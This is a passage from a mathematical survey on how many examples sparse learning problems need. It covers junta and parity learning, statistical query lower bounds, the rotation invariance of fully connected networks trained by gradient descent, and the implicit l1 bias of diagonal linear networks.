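The term with the logarithm is the error added by having to find the k inputs, and it is essentially the Lasso's error rate. The other term is the error of estimating the function when the k inputs are already known. Reducing this second term to ε takes $\varepsilon^{-(1+k/2\alpha)}$ examples, which is exponential in k.

With k = 10, α = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is ten million examples, while finding the inputs takes about 6,900. Increasing d to a million raises the 6,900 to 11,500 but leaves the ten million unchanged. Yang and Tokdar conclude that learning without further structure is feasible only if k is much smaller than log n. If the function is additive, meaning a sum of ten smooth functions of one input each, the first term becomes $k\,n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, and about 5,600 examples reduce it to 0.01.

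### Listing every product as a candidate

We can turn a nonlinear problem into a linear one by enlarging the dictionary. Every function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of inputs. A k-junta involves only products of the k inputs it depends on, so at most 2ᵏ of its weights are nonzero. If we make each product of up to m inputs a column of the matrix, we can apply the l1 methods of the previous section. If the inputs are uniformly random, the earlier theorem on random sample points guarantees recovery.

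The matrix has about $d^m/m!$ columns, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns, which is at most $m \log d$. The table gives figures for $d = 10{,}000$, with 1,000 examples and one bit of storage per matrix entry.

| Inputs per product | Number of columns | Logarithm | Size of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.25 megabytes |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 17.7 | 6 gigabytes |
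| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 25.8 | 21 terabytes |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 77 | 3 × 10³⁵ bytes |

Going from single inputs to products of three inputs multiplies the logarithm by 2.8 and the number of matrix columns by 17 million. *Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (2014) notes that compressed sensing can learn sparse polynomials from a near-optimal number of examples, but that the matrix needs a column for every monomial that might occur.

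Negahban and Shah (2012) allowed products of any number of inputs. According to *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), l1 minimisation then recovers a sum of k such products from order k²d examples. The dictionary contains 2ᵈ products, so the factor d is again the logarithm of its size, up to a constant. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, k²d is a million. For terms from a known list of P products, Stobbe and Krause (2012) replaced k² with k, giving a bound of order k log⁴ P.

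### Bounded functions of low degree

A polynomial of degree m can have all of its roughly $d^m/m!$ weights nonzero. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) proved in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* that order log d random examples are still enough to approximate it if its values on ±1 inputs stay between −1 and 1. The classical algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan used order $d^m\log d$ examples, and Iyer and colleagues had lowered this to $d^{m-1}\log d$ earlier in 2021.

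The number of examples can be so small because a bounded polynomial is always approximately sparse. For a linear function $\sum_j w_jx_j$, we can choose the sign of each input to match its weight, which gives the value $\sum_j|w_j|$. If no value exceeds 1, the l1 norm of the weights is at most 1. For higher degrees, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which dates from 1931 in its original form, gives

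$$\left(\sum_S |w_S|^{\frac{2m}{m+1}}\right)^{\frac{m+1}{2m}} \le B_m,$$

where $w_S$ is the weight of the product of the inputs in S, and $B_m$ depends on the degree but not on d. The exponent is 1 for linear functions, 4/3 for degree 2, and always less than 2. With an exponent of 2 the inequality would be useless here, because d weights of size $1/\sqrt d$ have squares that add up to 1 however small they are.

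The algorithm estimates each weight by averaging the output times the corresponding product over the examples. About $\log(d^m)/b^2$ examples make all the estimates accurate to within b at once. It then sets every estimate smaller in absolute value than the threshold $(1+\sqrt{m+1})\,b$ to zero. The inequality limits how many weights can exceed the threshold, and so how much error their estimates add up to. It also limits the sum of the squares of the weights below the threshold. With a suitable b, the mean squared error is below ε with probability 1 − δ once

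$$n \ge \frac{e^8m^2}{\varepsilon^{m+1}}\,B_m^{2m}\,\log\frac d\delta.$$

The algorithm still has to compute all $d^m/m!$ averages, so it saves examples but not computation.

The best bound on $B_m$ in 2021 was $\exp(C\sqrt{m\log m})$, which multiplies the number of examples by about $\exp(Cm^{3/2}\sqrt{\log m})$. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, September 2026) proves that $B_m$ is at most of order $m^{27}$, and *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) lowers the exponent to 2.943. Either result reduces the factor to $m^{O(m)}$. That is close to the best possible, because *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) shows that any method needs order $2^m \log d$ examples when $d$ is large.

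These bounds describe how the number of examples grows with d, and their constants are enormous. For m = 3, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the formula gives at least 3.7 billion examples. The saving also depends on accepting some error. Eskenazis and colleagues proved that to identify the polynomial exactly, a learner needs as many examples as there are products of up to m inputs, even if the learner chooses the examples. For d = 10,000 and m = 3, that is 1.7 × 10¹¹ examples.

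### Statistical queries

Parities are the clearest example of functions that take few examples but much computation to learn. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, 118 examples determine the support, but there are far too many possible supports to try them all. A statistical-computational gap is a range of sample sizes that would suffice with unlimited computation, but for which no fast algorithm is known or believed to exist. With current techniques, such gaps can be proved only for restricted classes of algorithms.

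A statistical query algorithm never sees single examples. It chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the distribution of examples, with an error of up to τ, the tolerance. It can repeat this with other functions as often as it likes. Suppose that the inputs are uniform and the label y is the parity of an unknown support S, written $\chi_S(x)$. Since y is either 1 or −1, we can write any query as

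$$q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x),$$

where a is the mean of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b is half their difference. The average of a doesn't depend on S, so all the information about S is in the average of $\chi_S(x)b(x)$. That average is the weight of the product $\chi_S$ when we write b as a sum of products. The squares of all the weights add up to the average of b², which is at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² supports can therefore have a weight above τ in absolute value.

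For every other support, the average of a alone is a valid answer within the tolerance. If the algorithm always receives this answer, each query rules out fewer than 1/τ² candidates, so identifying the support takes at least about

$$\tau^2\binom{d}{k}$$

queries. With a constant tolerance and fixed k, this is of order dᵏ. For d = 50, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, it is 196 queries. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, it is 2.7 × 10³¹. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The number of queries times the number of examples per query therefore stays at or above the number of supports.

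Gradient descent also uses the data through averages, because each entry of the gradient is an average over a batch of examples. The bound therefore applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients on any architecture, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. A later section covers their experiments with networks on parities.

### How Gaussian elimination gets around the bound

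A learner with access to individual examples can do better when the labels contain no errors. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the label becomes the sum of the k relevant bits modulo 2. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknown bits, which indicate which inputs are in the support. Slightly more than d random examples determine these bits, and Gaussian elimination finds them in about d³ steps, or 10¹² for d = 10,000.

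Elimination doesn't reach the k log d bound, because it uses about 10,000 examples where 118 would be enough. With fewer than d equations there are many solutions, so the learner has to search for the sparse one. Elimination also fails as soon as some labels are wrong, because it adds up thousands of equations. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 5,000 labels is correct with a probability that exceeds one half by less than 10⁻⁴³.

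Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that learning sparse parities from noisy labels takes time of order $d^{ck}$ for some constant c > 0, even if the error rate shrinks like a small power of 1/d. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this. The fastest known algorithm takes about $d^{0.8k}$ steps (Beretta, 2025, *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*).

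The difficulty largely disappears if the learner can choose the input vectors. The learner starts with two vectors that have different labels, which typically differ in about 5,000 of the 10,000 positions. It switches half of those positions in one vector and queries the label of the result. The new label differs from the label of one of the original two vectors, which gives a new pair with different labels and half as many differing positions. After about 13 such steps, the pair differs in a single position, which must be relevant. Repeating this with pairs that agree on the relevant positions already found identifies all ten in about 150 queries, with almost no computation.

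### The fastest known algorithms for juntas

Many juntas are easier than parities. If the rule is a majority vote, every relevant input is correlated with the output, and computing d correlations finds them all. Parity is hard because no product of fewer than k inputs has any correlation with the output. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved that parities are the hardest juntas, in the sense that a fast algorithm for noisy parities on uniform inputs would give a fast algorithm for all k-juntas.

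Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2004) found the first substantial improvement on trying all supports. Their algorithm tests all products of up to t inputs for a correlation with the output, which takes about $d^t$ steps. If a non-constant junta has no such correlation, a known theorem implies that it is a polynomial of degree at most k − t in arithmetic modulo 2. Gaussian elimination can then find the polynomial, with one unknown for each of about $d^{k-t}$ products. If multiplying two N × N matrices takes $N^\omega$ steps, the elimination takes about $d^{\omega(k-t)}$. The two steps take equally long when t = ωk/(ω + 1), so the total is about $d^{\omega k/(\omega+1)}$, or roughly $d^{0.7k}$ with ω about 2.37. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) gives the same exponent.

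Valiant later lowered this to about $d^{0.6k}$, which is still the best known, as Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) report in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, that is 10²⁴ steps, or about 30 million years at a billion steps per second.

All of this assumes exactly uniform inputs. If the ±1 inputs are independent with mean μ instead of 0, the covariance between a relevant input and a k-sparse parity is $\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$. For k = 3 and μ = 0.2 this is 0.038, which is detectable with tens of thousands of examples. For k = 10 it is only 5 × 10⁻⁷, and detecting it takes more than 10¹² examples, though this number grows only logarithmically with d. Kalai and Teng showed that small random shifts in the means make all juntas learnable in time polynomial in d and 2ᵏ. Chandrasekaran and Klivans extended this to dependent inputs, if each input interacts directly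 with only a few others. They measure the correlation between an input and the output while holding the input's neighbours fixed, so irrelevant inputs no longer appear relevant.

### Hardness when the input distribution is arbitrary

In November 2026, Vardi proved that learning juntas is hard under a standard type of cryptographic assumption. In the learning-with-errors problem, an algorithm receives random vectors and the inner product of each with a secret vector, computed modulo a number q and slightly perturbed. It must distinguish these products from random numbers. If no algorithm can do this in time $2^{o(N)}$ for vectors of length N, then no polynomial-time algorithm learns k-juntas when k grows faster than log log d · log log log d, even if it may return a predictor that is not a junta. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had shown in 2010 that juntas with k of order log d are hard to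 learn, but under less studied assumptions.

When k is about log d, Vardi's result rules out running times of $d^{o(\log d/(\log\log d)^2)}$, while trying every support takes $d^{O(\log d)}$. The theorem is asymptotic in d. At d = 10,000, log d/(log log d)² is only about 1 (using base-2 logarithms, as in the theorem), so the bound gives almost no information about a problem of that size.

In Vardi's distribution-free setting, the learner must succeed for every input distribution. The theorem therefore shows that some distributions are hard, but uniform inputs may not be among them. For uniform inputs, the evidence of hardness is still the statistical query bound and the lack of a fast algorithm for noisy parities after decades of attempts.

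### Functions built from small steps

A function can depend on all its inputs and still consist of simple steps. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each with at most a constant number of inputs. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' weight norms stays below a limit. They proved that the error on new data of the network with the smallest training error falls at a rate that depends on the number of inputs of each step and the number of levels, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. For 1,024 inputs combined in pairs through ten levels of Lipschitz functions, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/62}$, compared with $n^{-1/513}$ for the best method without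 this structure. Both are far too slow to be useful, and Huang and colleagues don't know whether their rate is the best possible. They also don't show that gradient descent would find the network with the smallest training error. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all compositionally sparse functions from examples. This follows because Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, and Goldreich and colleagues showed in 1986 that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all efficiently computable functions.

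## Why a fully connected network can need about d samples for one relevant input

Gradient descent on an ordinary network can need far more samples than the k log(d/k) bound, even when the problem takes almost no computation to solve. Suppose the output is a copy of one of the d inputs. The Lasso finds that input from order log d examples, while a fully connected network can need about d. The cause is a symmetry in the network's initialization and in the gradient descent updates.

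### Rotation invariance

Let the rows of A be the training inputs, y their labels, and $\hat y(x \mid A, y)$ the prediction that a learning algorithm makes at a new input x after training. Multiplying inputs by an orthogonal matrix U preserves all lengths and angles, and we call any such U a rotation, including reflections. Rotating every training input turns A into $AU^T$. The algorithm is rotation invariant if

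$$\hat y(Ux \mid AU^T, y) = \hat y(x \mid A, y)$$

for every rotation, training set and new input. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the two sides only need to have the same distribution.

Least squares with an l2 penalty has this property. If w is the best weight vector for the original data, then Uw is the best one for the rotated data, because Uw and Ux have the same inner product as w and x, and Uw has the same length as w. The Lasso does not have this property because rotation can change the l1 norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the l1 norm from 1 to 1.41.

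Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) prove in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* that a neural network is rotation invariant if its first layer is fully connected, gradient descent trains that layer, and rotations don't change the distribution of the layer's starting weights. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance meet the last condition, as do weights that all start at zero.

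We can write the network as $N(W^Tx, Z)$, where each column of $W$ holds the incoming weights of one first-layer neuron and $Z$ holds all other parameters, including the biases. One training run uses the original data and starts from $(W_0, Z_0)$. A second uses the data rotated by $U$ and starts from $(UW_0, Z_0)$. We can show by induction that if the first run has parameters $(W_t, Z_t)$ after $t$ steps, the second has $(UW_t, Z_t)$.

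The claim holds at t = 0. Suppose it holds after t steps. On a rotated input, the second run's first layer computes

$$(UW_t)^T(Ux) = W_t^TU^TUx = W_t^Tx,$$

the same numbers as in the first run. Everything later in the network is therefore the same too, including the loss and the gradient for Z. The gradient for W on one example is $x\delta^T$, where δ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's sums. In the second run it is $Ux\delta^T$, so the step multiplies the change in W by U, and the claim holds after t + 1 steps. The second run's prediction at Ux thus equals the first run's prediction at x. Since $UW_0$ has the same distribution as $W_0$, an ordinary random start on the rotated data gives the same distribution of predictions.

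The proof makes no assumption about the later layers, so it covers networks of any depth and width. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) extends it to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, l2 penalties and changing learning rates.

### Why the symmetry costs examples

A rotation-invariant algorithm makes the same errors on a problem and on every rotated copy of it. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, rotating them does not change their distribution. Learning to copy $x_1$ is then exactly as hard for the algorithm as learning a weighted sum of all 10,000 inputs whose weights have l2 norm 1. That sum has about 10,000 unknowns. The algorithm cannot exploit the fact that all but one of the weights are zero when the target is $x_1$, because sparsity depends on the choice of axes and the algorithm treats all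 choices alike.

Warmuth and colleagues calculated that, for Gaussian inputs, any rotation-invariant algorithm trained on n of d examples has an expected squared loss, averaged over all d, of at least $(1-n/d)^2$. Least squares attains this value. With d = 10,000 and 5,000 training examples, it is 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Yet a single exact Gaussian measurement is in principle enough to identify the relevant input, as noted earlier.

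### Ng's theorem for classification

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) had already used rotation invariance in this way, for labels that equal 1 if $x_1$ is at least some threshold t and 0 otherwise. The proof starts from a classical result about linear classifiers, which output 1 when a weighted sum θ·x reaches a threshold. The result is that for any learning algorithm, there is some input distribution and linear classifier for which the algorithm needs at least order d/ε examples to reach error ε.

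Rotating the inputs so that θ points along the first axis turns the classifier into a threshold on $x_1$ alone, so only one input is relevant. A rotation-invariant algorithm makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it still needs order d/ε examples.

Ng also proved that logistic regression with an l1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with d and polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the weights. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the error with an l2 penalty quickly approached 50% as the number of inputs grew to 1,000, while the error with an l1 penalty stayed low.

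Li and colleagues point out that this kind of proof chooses the hard problem after fixing the algorithm, so a problem that is hard for one network might be easy for the same network with a different learning rate or penalty. Closing this gap requires a single problem that is hard for all rotation-invariant algorithms.

### The proof with Hadamard matrices

Warmuth and colleagues found such a problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take a Hadamard matrix H with d rows and columns, whose first column consists of ones. For d = 4, the rows can be

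$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,1,-1),\quad (1,1,-1,-1),\quad (1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each input is a row i multiplied by a sign $s_i$, which is chosen by a separate coin toss for each row. The label is the input's first entry, $s_i$, so the correct function is again $f(x) = x_1$. The algorithm trains on n of the d examples.

Let D be the diagonal matrix with the signs on its diagonal, so that the inputs are the rows of DH, and consider the rotation $U = DH/\sqrt d$. Since $HH^T = dI$ and $D^2 = I$, the rotated inputs are the rows of

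$$DH\,U^T = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,DHH^TD = \sqrt d\,I.$$

After the rotation, example i has the value √d in position i and zeros elsewhere, whatever the signs were. The inputs no longer contain any information about the labels, and the labels are independent coin tosses. The n training labels therefore give no clue to the others. The best prediction for an unseen example is 0, with an expected squared loss of 1. A rotation-invariant algorithm makes the same predictions on the original inputs, so its expected loss, averaged over all d examples, is at least

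$$1 - \frac nd.$$

Gradient descent changes each first-layer neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. The unseen inputs are orthogonal to every training input, so each neuron's weighted sum on an unseen input keeps its random initial value throughout training.

Without the random signs, the bound is $1 - n/(d-1)$ when the target is any column of H other than the first and the training examples are chosen at random. Derezinski and Warmuth conjectured in 2014 that this problem is hard for every neural network trained by gradient descent, and the proof confirms it for networks that meet the three conditions above.

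A method that compares each input with the labels separately can easily find the relevant one. As with parities, each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 20 examples are almost always enough for d = 8,192.

### Comparison with a diagonal network

Warmuth and colleagues compare these bounds with a diagonal network, which they call spindly. It is a linear model whose weights are each a product of trainable factors, such as $w_j = u_jv_j$, so each input has its own two-step path to the output. Rotating the inputs mixes these paths, and gradient descent on this network is not rotation invariant. Amid and Warmuth had already proved that the network's expected loss after n examples is of order log(d)/n. The next section covers their argument, which is related to the l1 norm.

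Amid and Warmuth's bound assumes inputs and labels between 0 and 1, and it clips the predictions, whereas the Hadamard inputs are ±1. To compare like with like, Warmuth and colleagues shifted the inputs and labels to 0 and 1. The lower bound then becomes

$$\frac14\left(1-\frac{n}{d-1}\right).$$

It is a quarter as large because always predicting 1/2 now gives a loss of 1/4, whereas always predicting 0 gave a loss of 1 before. The table uses d = 8,192, and its last column leaves out a constant factor.

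| Training examples n | Rotation invariant, ±1 inputs: at least | Rotation invariant, 0/1 inputs: at least | Diagonal network, 0/1 inputs: order log(d)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.247 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

A rotation-invariant algorithm needs at least 6,550 examples to reach a loss of 0.05 on the 0/1 problem, while log(d)/n falls to 0.05 at 180 examples. In simulations with random ±1 inputs, the diagonal network's loss fell exponentially, faster than the proved rate.

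No single starting point avoids the lower bound for all d possible targets. If every first-layer neuron started with weight 1 on the relevant input and 0 elsewhere, the network would need no examples, but that starting point depends on which input is relevant. For linear networks with two fully connected layers, Warmuth and colleagues prove that after n examples the loss, averaged over the Hadamard columns as targets, is at least $1-(2n+1)/d$ for any starting weights. This is because the trained weights lie in a space of at most 2n + 1 dimensions that is the same for every target, while the d targets span d dimensions.

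### More examples than inputs

The bounds above vanish once n reaches d, because d independent examples without noise determine every weight. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that the handicap continues past that point when the labels are noisy. This matters because most practical data sets have more examples than inputs.

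The proof of the lower bound uses n = md examples, consisting of m copies of a randomly rotated set of d orthogonal input vectors. Each label is the first coordinate of the input plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error on every rotated version of the problem, so its error equals the average over all rotations. That average is at least the error of the best possible method when the weight vector is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere.

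That best method is very close to ridge regression, which is least squares with an l2 penalty. In d dimensions, each entry of a random unit vector has variance about 1/d. The data estimate each entry with error variance σ²/(md). Combining the two gives a remaining variance of

$$\frac{1}{d + md/\sigma^2} = \frac1d\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}$$

per entry. Adding up the d entries, and correcting slightly for the difference between the sphere and a Gaussian, gives the lower bound

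$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m},$$

which is about σ²d/n when m is large. In simulations with d = 1,024, gradient descent and ridge regression reached this bound but did not get below it.

By contrast, a multiplicative update closely related to gradient descent on a diagonal network has an error of order σ² log(d)/n. With d = 10,000, σ = 1 and two million examples, the lower bound for rotation-invariant algorithms is 0.0050, while the multiplicative update, stopped after 400 steps, has an error below 0.00008 with 99% probability. Early stopping is essential because all these methods eventually reach the same least squares solution, which fits the noise. The multiplicative update passes close to the sparse target on the way there, whereas gradient descent fits the signal and the noise at the same rate.

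Classification has this problem even without added noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers independent Gaussian inputs and a k-sparse weight vector w of length 1. The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ and −1 otherwise. If the learner received these probabilities, d independent examples would determine w. A sampled label gives much less information, because an input whose probability of label 1 is 0.6 still gets −1 in 40% of cases.

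Excess risk is the amount by which the average logistic loss on new data exceeds the smallest achievable value. When n is at least of order d, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n. The reported excess risk for the diagonal network with early stopping is of order k log(d)/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the first rate is about 109 times the second.

The upper bound is less complete than the lower bound. Its main theorem contains an extra error term, about 3% of the squared length of w in this model, that does not shrink as n grows. Another term is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest nonzero weight. If all k weights are equal, at $1/\sqrt k$ each, that term grows like k² log d instead of k log d. However, in the paper's simulations with k = 5, d = 50 and n = 1,000, the diagonal network had a lower error than the single-layer model.

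### Optimisers that act on coordinates

The proof of rotation invariance requires gradient descent on the first layer, but many practitioners use Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Sign-based optimisers such as Lion use only the sign of each entry. With either method, rotating the gradient does not generally rotate the step in the same way. For the gradient (2, 1), a sign-based step points along (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12), whose signs are again (1, 1), so the step still points along (1, 1) instead of rotating to (0, 1).

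*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts nine optimisers by whether they preserve rotational symmetry. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size preserve it. Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, Lion and signSGD with momentum break it. Singh studied rotations between two matrices whose product forms the model, not rotations of the inputs, but the same reasoning covers input rotations for Muon. Rotating the inputs multiplies the first layer's gradient by U, and Muon's update changes by the same factor. A fully connected network trained with Muon therefore remains subject to the lower bounds.

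Adam can be sensitive to the choice of axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate clusters of points in the plane. On the original data, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After rotating the data by less than six degrees, they found that Adam also learned a straight line, and a worse one than gradient descent did. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters.

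Breaking the symmetry removes the lower bound but does not guarantee that log d examples are enough. Warmuth and colleagues solved for the path of AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, on their noisy regression problem and found that it bends away from the sparse target. The relevant input starts with a large gradient, and the others have small ones caused by noise. AdaGrad divides each gradient by its own typical size, which removes this difference, so the weights on the irrelevant inputs grow too quickly. Whether Adam has the same effect on sparse targets in deep networks is an open question.

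An l1 penalty on the first layer's weights also breaks the rotational symmetry, and unlike AdaGrad's scaling, it favours sparse weights. Like Adam, it still treats the inputs interchangeably, but this weaker symmetry doesn't prevent finding one relevant input. The Lasso has the same symmetry and can find the input from about log d samples.

### Convolution and weight sharing

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. Its structure therefore depends on which inputs are neighbours, and rotating the inputs destroys that information. Li and colleagues used this to separate convolutional from fully connected networks on a single task. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is the sign of

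$$\sum_{i\le d/2}x_i^2 - \sum_{i>d/2}x_i^2.$$

A suitable two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not depend on d, but any rotation-invariant algorithm needs order d². After an unknown rotation, the learner would have to find which d/2-dimensional subspace contributes with a plus sign, and describing such a subspace takes d²/4 numbers. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, that is about 2.4 million.

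The function depends on every input, so the gap here doesn't come from having few relevant inputs. A wide enough fully connected network can also compute anything the convolutional one can, so the difference isn't in what they can represent. In experiments on Gaussian inputs and on photographs, with labels based on comparing the brightness of two colour channels, convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones from the same number of examples.

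Adam does not close this gap entirely. For a different task, which resembles classifying image textures, Li and colleagues proved that any algorithm that treats the inputs interchangeably needs at least order d examples. This includes training a fully connected network with Adam, whereas a convolutional network can again learn the task from a constant number of examples.

### Inputs that reveal the axes

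The bounds for n above d assume that the input distribution is the same in every direction. In real data, the inputs usually have different variances, which a learner can use to find the axes. Warmuth and colleagues give an example in which the relevant input has twice the scale of the others, so the direction of greatest variance is the sparse target. A method that finds this direction and uses it as the weight vector is rotation invariant and predicts perfectly apart from the noise.

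Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, so unequal variances also help it when the relevant input has high variance, but hurt it when that input has low variance. Helpful differences in scale can also be created by a method that Warmuth and colleagues call priming, which fits ordinary least squares, multiplies each input by its fitted weight, and then fits ridge regression to the rescaled inputs. With 100,000 examples and σ = 1, the irrelevant inputs have fitted weights of about 0.003, so the rescaling nearly removes them. Priming achieves an error rate similar to the diagonal network's. Both of its fitting steps are rotation invariant, but the rescaling between them acts on individual inputs.

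Inputs with equal variances can still reveal the axes if they aren't Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions in which the data are far from Gaussian, and Ng lists it among the preprocessing steps that preserve rotation invariance. Given enough inputs, it can recover the original axes when the coordinates are independent and ±1, and a sparse method could then be applied along those axes. Rotation invariance alone therefore doesn't always prevent a method from exploiting sparsity, but a network trained by gradient descent doesn't explicitly perform ICA.

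Experiments suggest that the disadvantage of rotation-invariant methods shrinks on less symmetric inputs but does not disappear. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the inputs variances that fell off as a power law, the excess risk of the rotation-invariant method grew more slowly than d, but the diagonal network still did better. Nobody has proved a lower bound for this case.

Warmuth and colleagues also tested networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared an ordinary first layer with one in which each weight was a product of two factors. Both networks classified 85% of the test images correctly. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding noise pixels, the network with factored weights still reached 85%, while the ordinary one fell to 71%. The ordinary network gave the noise pixels weights almost as large as those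 of the image pixels.

### Rotating tabular data

Tables of unrelated columns, such as age, income and blood pressure, are a natural test because each column has its own meaning. Decision trees split on one column at a time, so they depend on the axes. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 data sets, using at most 10,000 training examples in the main comparison. The trees did better at every tuning budget, but the networks did better after the researchers rotated the columns at random.

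Every data set had at least ten times as many examples as columns, so the results for noisy labels are more relevant here than the Hadamard bound. Many columns were nearly useless, and removing up to half of them barely affected boosted trees. Rotation spreads the useless columns over all the inputs, so the trees can no longer ignore them. But rotation invariance explains only part of why the networks did worse. Grinsztajn and colleagues also found that smoothing the training labels hurt the trees much more than the networks, which suggests the networks had been missing irregular patterns in the original data.

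Their comparison covers networks from 2022. Some of these broke rotation invariance in the first layer by giving each column its own embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents its value, before mixing the columns. *TabPFN* (2022) is a transformer trained in advance on many synthetic tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. When the columns were rotated, it lost some accuracy, but less than boosted trees did. A successor published in *Nature* in 2025 represents every cell of the table separately, and it outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

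## When gradient descent minimises the l1 norm by itself

The lower bounds for rotation-invariant algorithms don't apply to diagonal linear networks. Gradient descent on such a network finds nearly the same solution as basis pursuit, although the loss measures only the fit to the data. So the k log(d/k) guarantee of compressed sensing also applies to the trained network.

### A multiplicative update

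Write each weight as a product of two factors, $w_j = u_jv_j$, and start every factor at the same small positive number α. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. We apply it to the loss $\tfrac12\|Aw-y\|_2^2$, and write $g = A^T(Aw-y)$ for the gradient with respect to w. By the chain rule, $u_j$ changes at the rate $-g_jv_j$ and $v_j$ at the rate $-g_ju_j$. The two factors start equal, so they stay equal, and

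$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -g_j(u_j^2+v_j^2) = -2\,w_j\,g_j.$$

Gradient flow on w itself would give $dw_j/dt = -g_j$. With the factors, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its current size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially.

While all the weights are tiny, $-g_j$ is close to the inner product of input j with the output y. Suppose this inner product is three times as large for a relevant input as for an irrelevant one, and both weights start at 10⁻¹². By the time the relevant weight has grown by a factor of 10¹² to reach 1, the irrelevant weight has grown by a factor of only 10⁴, to 10⁻⁸. If gradient descent acted on the weights directly, the irrelevant weight would have reached 1/3. Once the relevant weights account for the output, the gradient vanishes and the irrelevant weights stop growing.

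### The limit is the fit closest to the start

We can identify the limit of the flow with a distance that suits multiplicative updates. For two vectors z and w with no negative entries, let

$$D(z,w) = \sum_j\left(z_j\log\frac{z_j}{w_j} - z_j + w_j\right).$$

This is a Bregman divergence, the gap at z between a convex function and its tangent plane at w. It is zero when z = w and positive otherwise.

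Let z be any exact fit without negative entries, so that Az = y. As w moves along the flow, the distance to z changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(z,w) = \sum_j\frac{dw_j/dt}{w_j}(w_j-z_j) = -2\,\langle A^T(Aw-y),\,w-z\rangle = -2\,\|Aw-y\|_2^2.$$

The last step uses Az = y. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the distance to every exact fit shrinks at the same rate. The distance can't become negative, so its total decrease is finite, and the misfit $\|Aw-y\|_2$ must go to zero. *More is Less* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2021) uses this argument to show that the flow converges to an exact fit $w_\infty$.

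The distance to $w_\infty$ ends at zero, so it has shrunk by its entire starting value. The distance to any other fit z has shrunk by the same amount and is still not negative. Therefore

$$D(z,w_{\text{start}}) \ge D(w_\infty,w_{\text{start}})$$

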